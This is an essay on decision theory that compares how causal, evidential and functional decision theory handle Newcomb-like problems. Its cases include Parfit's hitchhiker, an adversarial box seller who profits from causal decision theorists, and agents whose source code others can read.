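Neal thinks somebody could run Newcomb's problem with present technology. With the usual payoffs, the predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time for EDT to recommend taking one box. In Neal's version, the predictor examines each participant and may look at facts such as her grades or place of birth. The predictor then fills the boxes, and the participant can think for as long as she likes before choosing. Neal expects statistical patterns in such facts to make the predictions accurate enough, but doubts that anyone will ever stage the game, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

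One of his conditions is that nothing the participant knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. If she knew that the predictor used only birthplace, she could work out the prediction from her own birthplace, and she would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem.

Neal argues that a participant in this realistic version should take both boxes. FDT seems to agree, since a predictor who relies on grades and birthplace is like the one who relies on nationality in MacAskill's example. Neal recommends taking one box only when the predictor is almost perfect, which he thinks would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the simulated person, and he argues that CDT then recommends one box too. So on his account CDT and FDT agree both when the predictor uses crude statistics and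 when the predictor runs a full simulation. They could still disagree when the predictor is a shrewd psychologist who works through the participant's reasoning without simulating her.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a cheap experiment of this kind with 1,305 participants. The researchers told participants that an AI had predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 if it had predicted one-boxing and nothing if it had predicted two-boxing. Belief in the AI's predictive power could lead people to give up a guaranteed reward. However, the researchers withheld information about the AI's reliability, so participants did not face Newcomb's problem in Neal's strict sense.

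### Information that people leak

*Newcomblike problems are the norm* (Soares 2014) argues that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem, because people form impressions of each other almost instantly and read facial expressions that are hard to control. Soares calls a situation "Newcomblike" whenever others can get and use even imperfect knowledge of what someone will decide. When he worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it to each of them differently, based on how he expected them to decide.

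His worked example is a job interview. The job is worth $100,000, and a candidate who comes across as confident gets it however she behaves in the interview. A candidate who comes across as shy does not get it, and if she then acts boldly, the interviewer laughs at her, which costs her $10.

| | She comes across as confident | She comes across as shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
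| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

A candidate who follows CDT takes the first impression as given. Acting timidly is then never worse and may be $10 better, so she acts timidly. But in Soares's example, people who know they will be timid come across as shy and get nothing, while people who know they will be bold come across as confident and get the job.

Soares admits that people usually handle such situations well, because they are nice to protect their reputations and their sense of honour and fairness changes the payoffs. He also grants that leaked knowledge often affects the payoffs too little to matter. So even if most dealings between people are Newcomblike in his sense, followers of CDT need not lose anything in most of them.

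The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) rejects this sort of comparison. It criticises a 2011 LessWrong post by SilasBarta, who counts a case as Newcomblike if someone can get a larger benefit only because she would harm herself in some possible outcomes. This broad definition fits an honest borrower as well as a one-boxer. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal also quotes, examined the proposed real-life examples and concluded that none was a genuine Newcomb problem. Many everyday cases also fail another of Neal's conditions, that participants have no interest in how their choice will affect later predictions, because people who do business together usually expect to meet again.

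### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker is a better candidate, because the two people in it may never meet again. A driver will rescue a stranger from the desert only if he expects her to pay him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, she would owe the driver $1,000 once they reached the city, and he detects lies with 99% accuracy.

Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the $1,000 once they were safe, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert. A follower of FDT pays. Suppose the driver recognises honest and dishonest promises with 99% accuracy. An agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and an agent who would not pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A disposition to pay is better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%, so he does not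 need extraordinary skill.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The rescue corresponds to the $1 million, and the payment to the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind. They wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. One explanation they suggest is that the hitchhiker's choice has moral overtones, since keeping the money means betraying someone who saved her life.

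The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker has a reason to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay him. In Yudkowsky's earlier version, where he spends $20 to earn $100, he profits on average from rescuing anyone who is more than 20% likely to pay. Employers, lenders and business partners also gain by finding people who keep their word. It is harder to say who would gain by paying people who break their word. The demon in Newcomb's Revenge, for example, may give away a million dollars and gets nothing back.

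But Newcomb's predictor gains nothing either, so Schwarz can still say that those two problems are equally far-fetched. The argument from incentives favours FDT only in cases like the hitchhiker's. Even there, some people pay for disloyalty. An intelligence service may pay a foreign official because he is willing to betray his own government. Like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, it rewards him for how he would treat someone else, though it also wants him to keep his promises to the service.

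### Whether trust depends on FDT

A comment under Schwarz's post offers a simpler explanation of trust. The commenter agrees that Newcomblike problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison, but people also care about integrity, their reputation and the other person. A hitchhiker who would feel worse about cheating her rescuer than about losing $1,000 will pay him even if she follows CDT, and a driver who can see this will rescue her. Once her feelings count as part of her utility, she no longer faces Parfit's problem, because paying is better for her even after she reaches the city.

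A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly argues that people vote, although one vote hardly matters, because they enjoy doing something public-spirited and like others to know about it. The post predicts that Bentham's Bulldog would pay the driver even if he could refuse without consequences. A follower of CDT who has no such feelings will still probably die in the desert, but this explanation weakens the claim that ordinary trust is evidence for FDT.

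Another commenter under the same post questioned whether FDT would tell the hitchhiker to pay a human driver. The driver reads her face, and her expression may be correlated with what she will do, but he is not running anything like her algorithm. If this is only a correlation, FDT should tell her to keep the money. Someone replied that a human driver may be quite good at predicting a human who is trying to follow FDT. The commenter answered that the driver's accuracy is irrelevant unless his prediction depends on the same algorithm. On this view, followers of CDT and FDT would both like to make themselves believe that they will pay, and then keep the money.

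The commenter later wondered whether FDT could recommend paying because the hitchhiker's belief is a consequence of FDT's output. This seems to be the best defence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who does no arithmetic but writes down whatever a calculator displays, so what she writes depends on the calculation. If the hitchhiker works out in the desert what she will do in the city, and her face shows the result, the driver is in the scribe's position and FDT recommends paying. If he judges her by her accent, or by an honest face she was born with, FDT recommends keeping the money. Soares's examples of first impressions therefore support FDT only when the impression comes from the person's reasoning about what she will do, and he does not estimate how often that happens.

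### A seller who profits from followers of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an adversary with an obvious motive. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

The box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average the seller gains, and the buyer loses, $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. A follower of CDT buys a box anyway. He knows that at least one box contains money, since the seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both. The probabilities he assigns to each box containing money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has paid, he believes the box is probably empty, as the seller does.

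The seller can also take money from a follower of CDT without selling him a box. Suppose she offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, and he cannot bind himself to refuse the box. He therefore pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would cost him nothing.

A seller can profit with any accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize. If she is right 51% of the time, she could use a prize of $2.02. She would gain $1 − 0.49 × $2.02, or about $0.01 per sale on average, and at least one box would still seem worth buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one computer program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer could try to protect himself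 by tossing a coin, but a seller who saw him do so could empty both boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that someone might keep following CDT despite Newcomb's problem, because he is so unlikely to face it. But the seller in their own problem makes money from followers of CDT, so she has a reason to look for them.

According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, theories that recommend one-boxing advise against buying either box. None of the critics of FDT discussed so far has published a scheme that profits from its followers in the same way. In most of their examples, the predictor gives money away. Anyone who collected the $100 in Bomb would get it from people who take Right. The bargainer who claims $9 of the $10 comes closest, but he still leaves the UDT agent with $1.

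FDT may not protect a buyer from every such seller. Suppose the seller predicts from a hidden trait that merely accompanies a preference for one box, as the lesion accompanies smoking. FDT, like CDT, then treats the contents of the boxes as independent of the buyer's decision and recommends buying. The trait would have to be hidden, because a buyer who knew he had it could choose the other box. It is unclear whether the seller could remain 75% accurate about buyers who reason this way.

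### Penalties for holding a theory

Penalising people who announce which theory they hold requires no prediction. Bentham's Bulldog says that academic philosophers will think you are silly if you adopt FDT, which will make you sad. He adds that adopting it would lower his own utility, because he enjoys arguing with its defenders. He also imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT.

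Ridicule is more common than Newcomb's predictor, but it is poor evidence about which theory gives good advice. Critics of FDT can face it too. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* calls his decision to post his attack on LessWrong "probably the second bravest" of its kind. When jaek doubted that problems involving copies or source code are fair, he had the impression that others considered this heresy. People ridicule what someone says, so an agent could avoid ridicule by following FDT without telling anyone.

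The imagined law would be harder to avoid if the government could read minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think that followers of FDT have no reason to switch theories in fair problems, but this problem would be unfair. If a follower of FDT could adopt CDT before the government examined her, FDT would probably recommend that.

Skalse (2021) shows in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that an organiser can also disadvantage a theory's followers without identifying them. In the example, a player may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, which holds $2,000 unless theory X permits taking it. As with the two buttons wired against a theory, whichever box X recommends, the other pays $1,000 more.

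Skalse points out that the organiser only needs to compute what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone can follow X. If that recommendation depends on the player's prior beliefs, the organiser must take those into account too. So the game may be easier to set up than Newcomb's problem, at least for a theory precise enough to compute. But the organiser earns nothing from the game, so there seems to be no reason to run it except to make a point about decision theory.

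### Agents whose code others can read

Prediction is easiest when the agent is a computer program. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. In principle, someone could predict any deterministic physical agent by making an atom-by-atom copy of it, though not with current technology.

jaek's main complaint about Newcomb's problem was that "there just isn't any mind reading" in the current world. People predict one another from past behaviour and from what others tell them. If somebody told him that he was in a Newcomb experiment, he would take both boxes, because he would not believe that anyone would use an accurate predictor on him. By the end of his essay, he sees why AI researchers take such predictors seriously. An AI could reason that its creators may hold copies of it and use them to predict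 what it will do. According to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, people originally developed FDT to reason about AIs that could inspect each other's source code.

If the hitchhiker were a program and the driver could run its code, the driver's forecast would clearly depend on the program's algorithm, and FDT would recommend paying. But access to code also makes unfair problems easier to set up. Someone who can check whether a program keeps its promises may be able to check which decision theory it follows, or simulate it in a game like drnickbone's. How a reader uses this access depends on its goals. A program looking for a trading partner has a reason to reward reliability, but a CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't its clone, even a reliable one.

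### Ignoring rare adversaries

Whether defenders of a decision theory can ignore unlikely problems depends on what they claim for it. If they claim that it correctly describes rational choice in every situation, a single possible counterexample refutes that claim. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore right that defenders of FDT cannot dismiss Bomb just because the scenario is so rare. They have to argue that taking Left is rational even in that scenario.

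Unlikely problems can also help in finding a general theory. A commenter under jaek's essay compares them to imaginary numbers, which can appear partway through solving a cubic equation even if only real solutions make sense. Similarly, developing a theory that can handle mind readers might be the easiest way to find one that works without them. This reason for studying unlikely problems applies equally to Newcomb's problem and Bomb.

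Someone who only wants a theory that serves her well can weigh each problem by its probability. If she has a one-in-a-billion chance of ever facing Newcomb's Revenge, losing a million dollars there costs her a tenth of a cent on average. If Newcomb's problem is just as unlikely, the advantage of one-boxing is worth no more than that. She can ignore both and choose her theory by how it handles problems involving hitchhikers, blackmailers and sellers. These are more likely to arise because somebody profits from them, and more such adversaries will appear if exploiting people like her is profitable.

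Vaniver, commenting under jaek's essay, similarly argues that it is worth doing worse in worlds that don't exist to do better in worlds that do, but that it is risky to assume mind reading is impossible. An agent who can never revise that assumption could keep losing to a real mind reader, whereas one who considers mind reading merely unlikely can learn from her first few losses.
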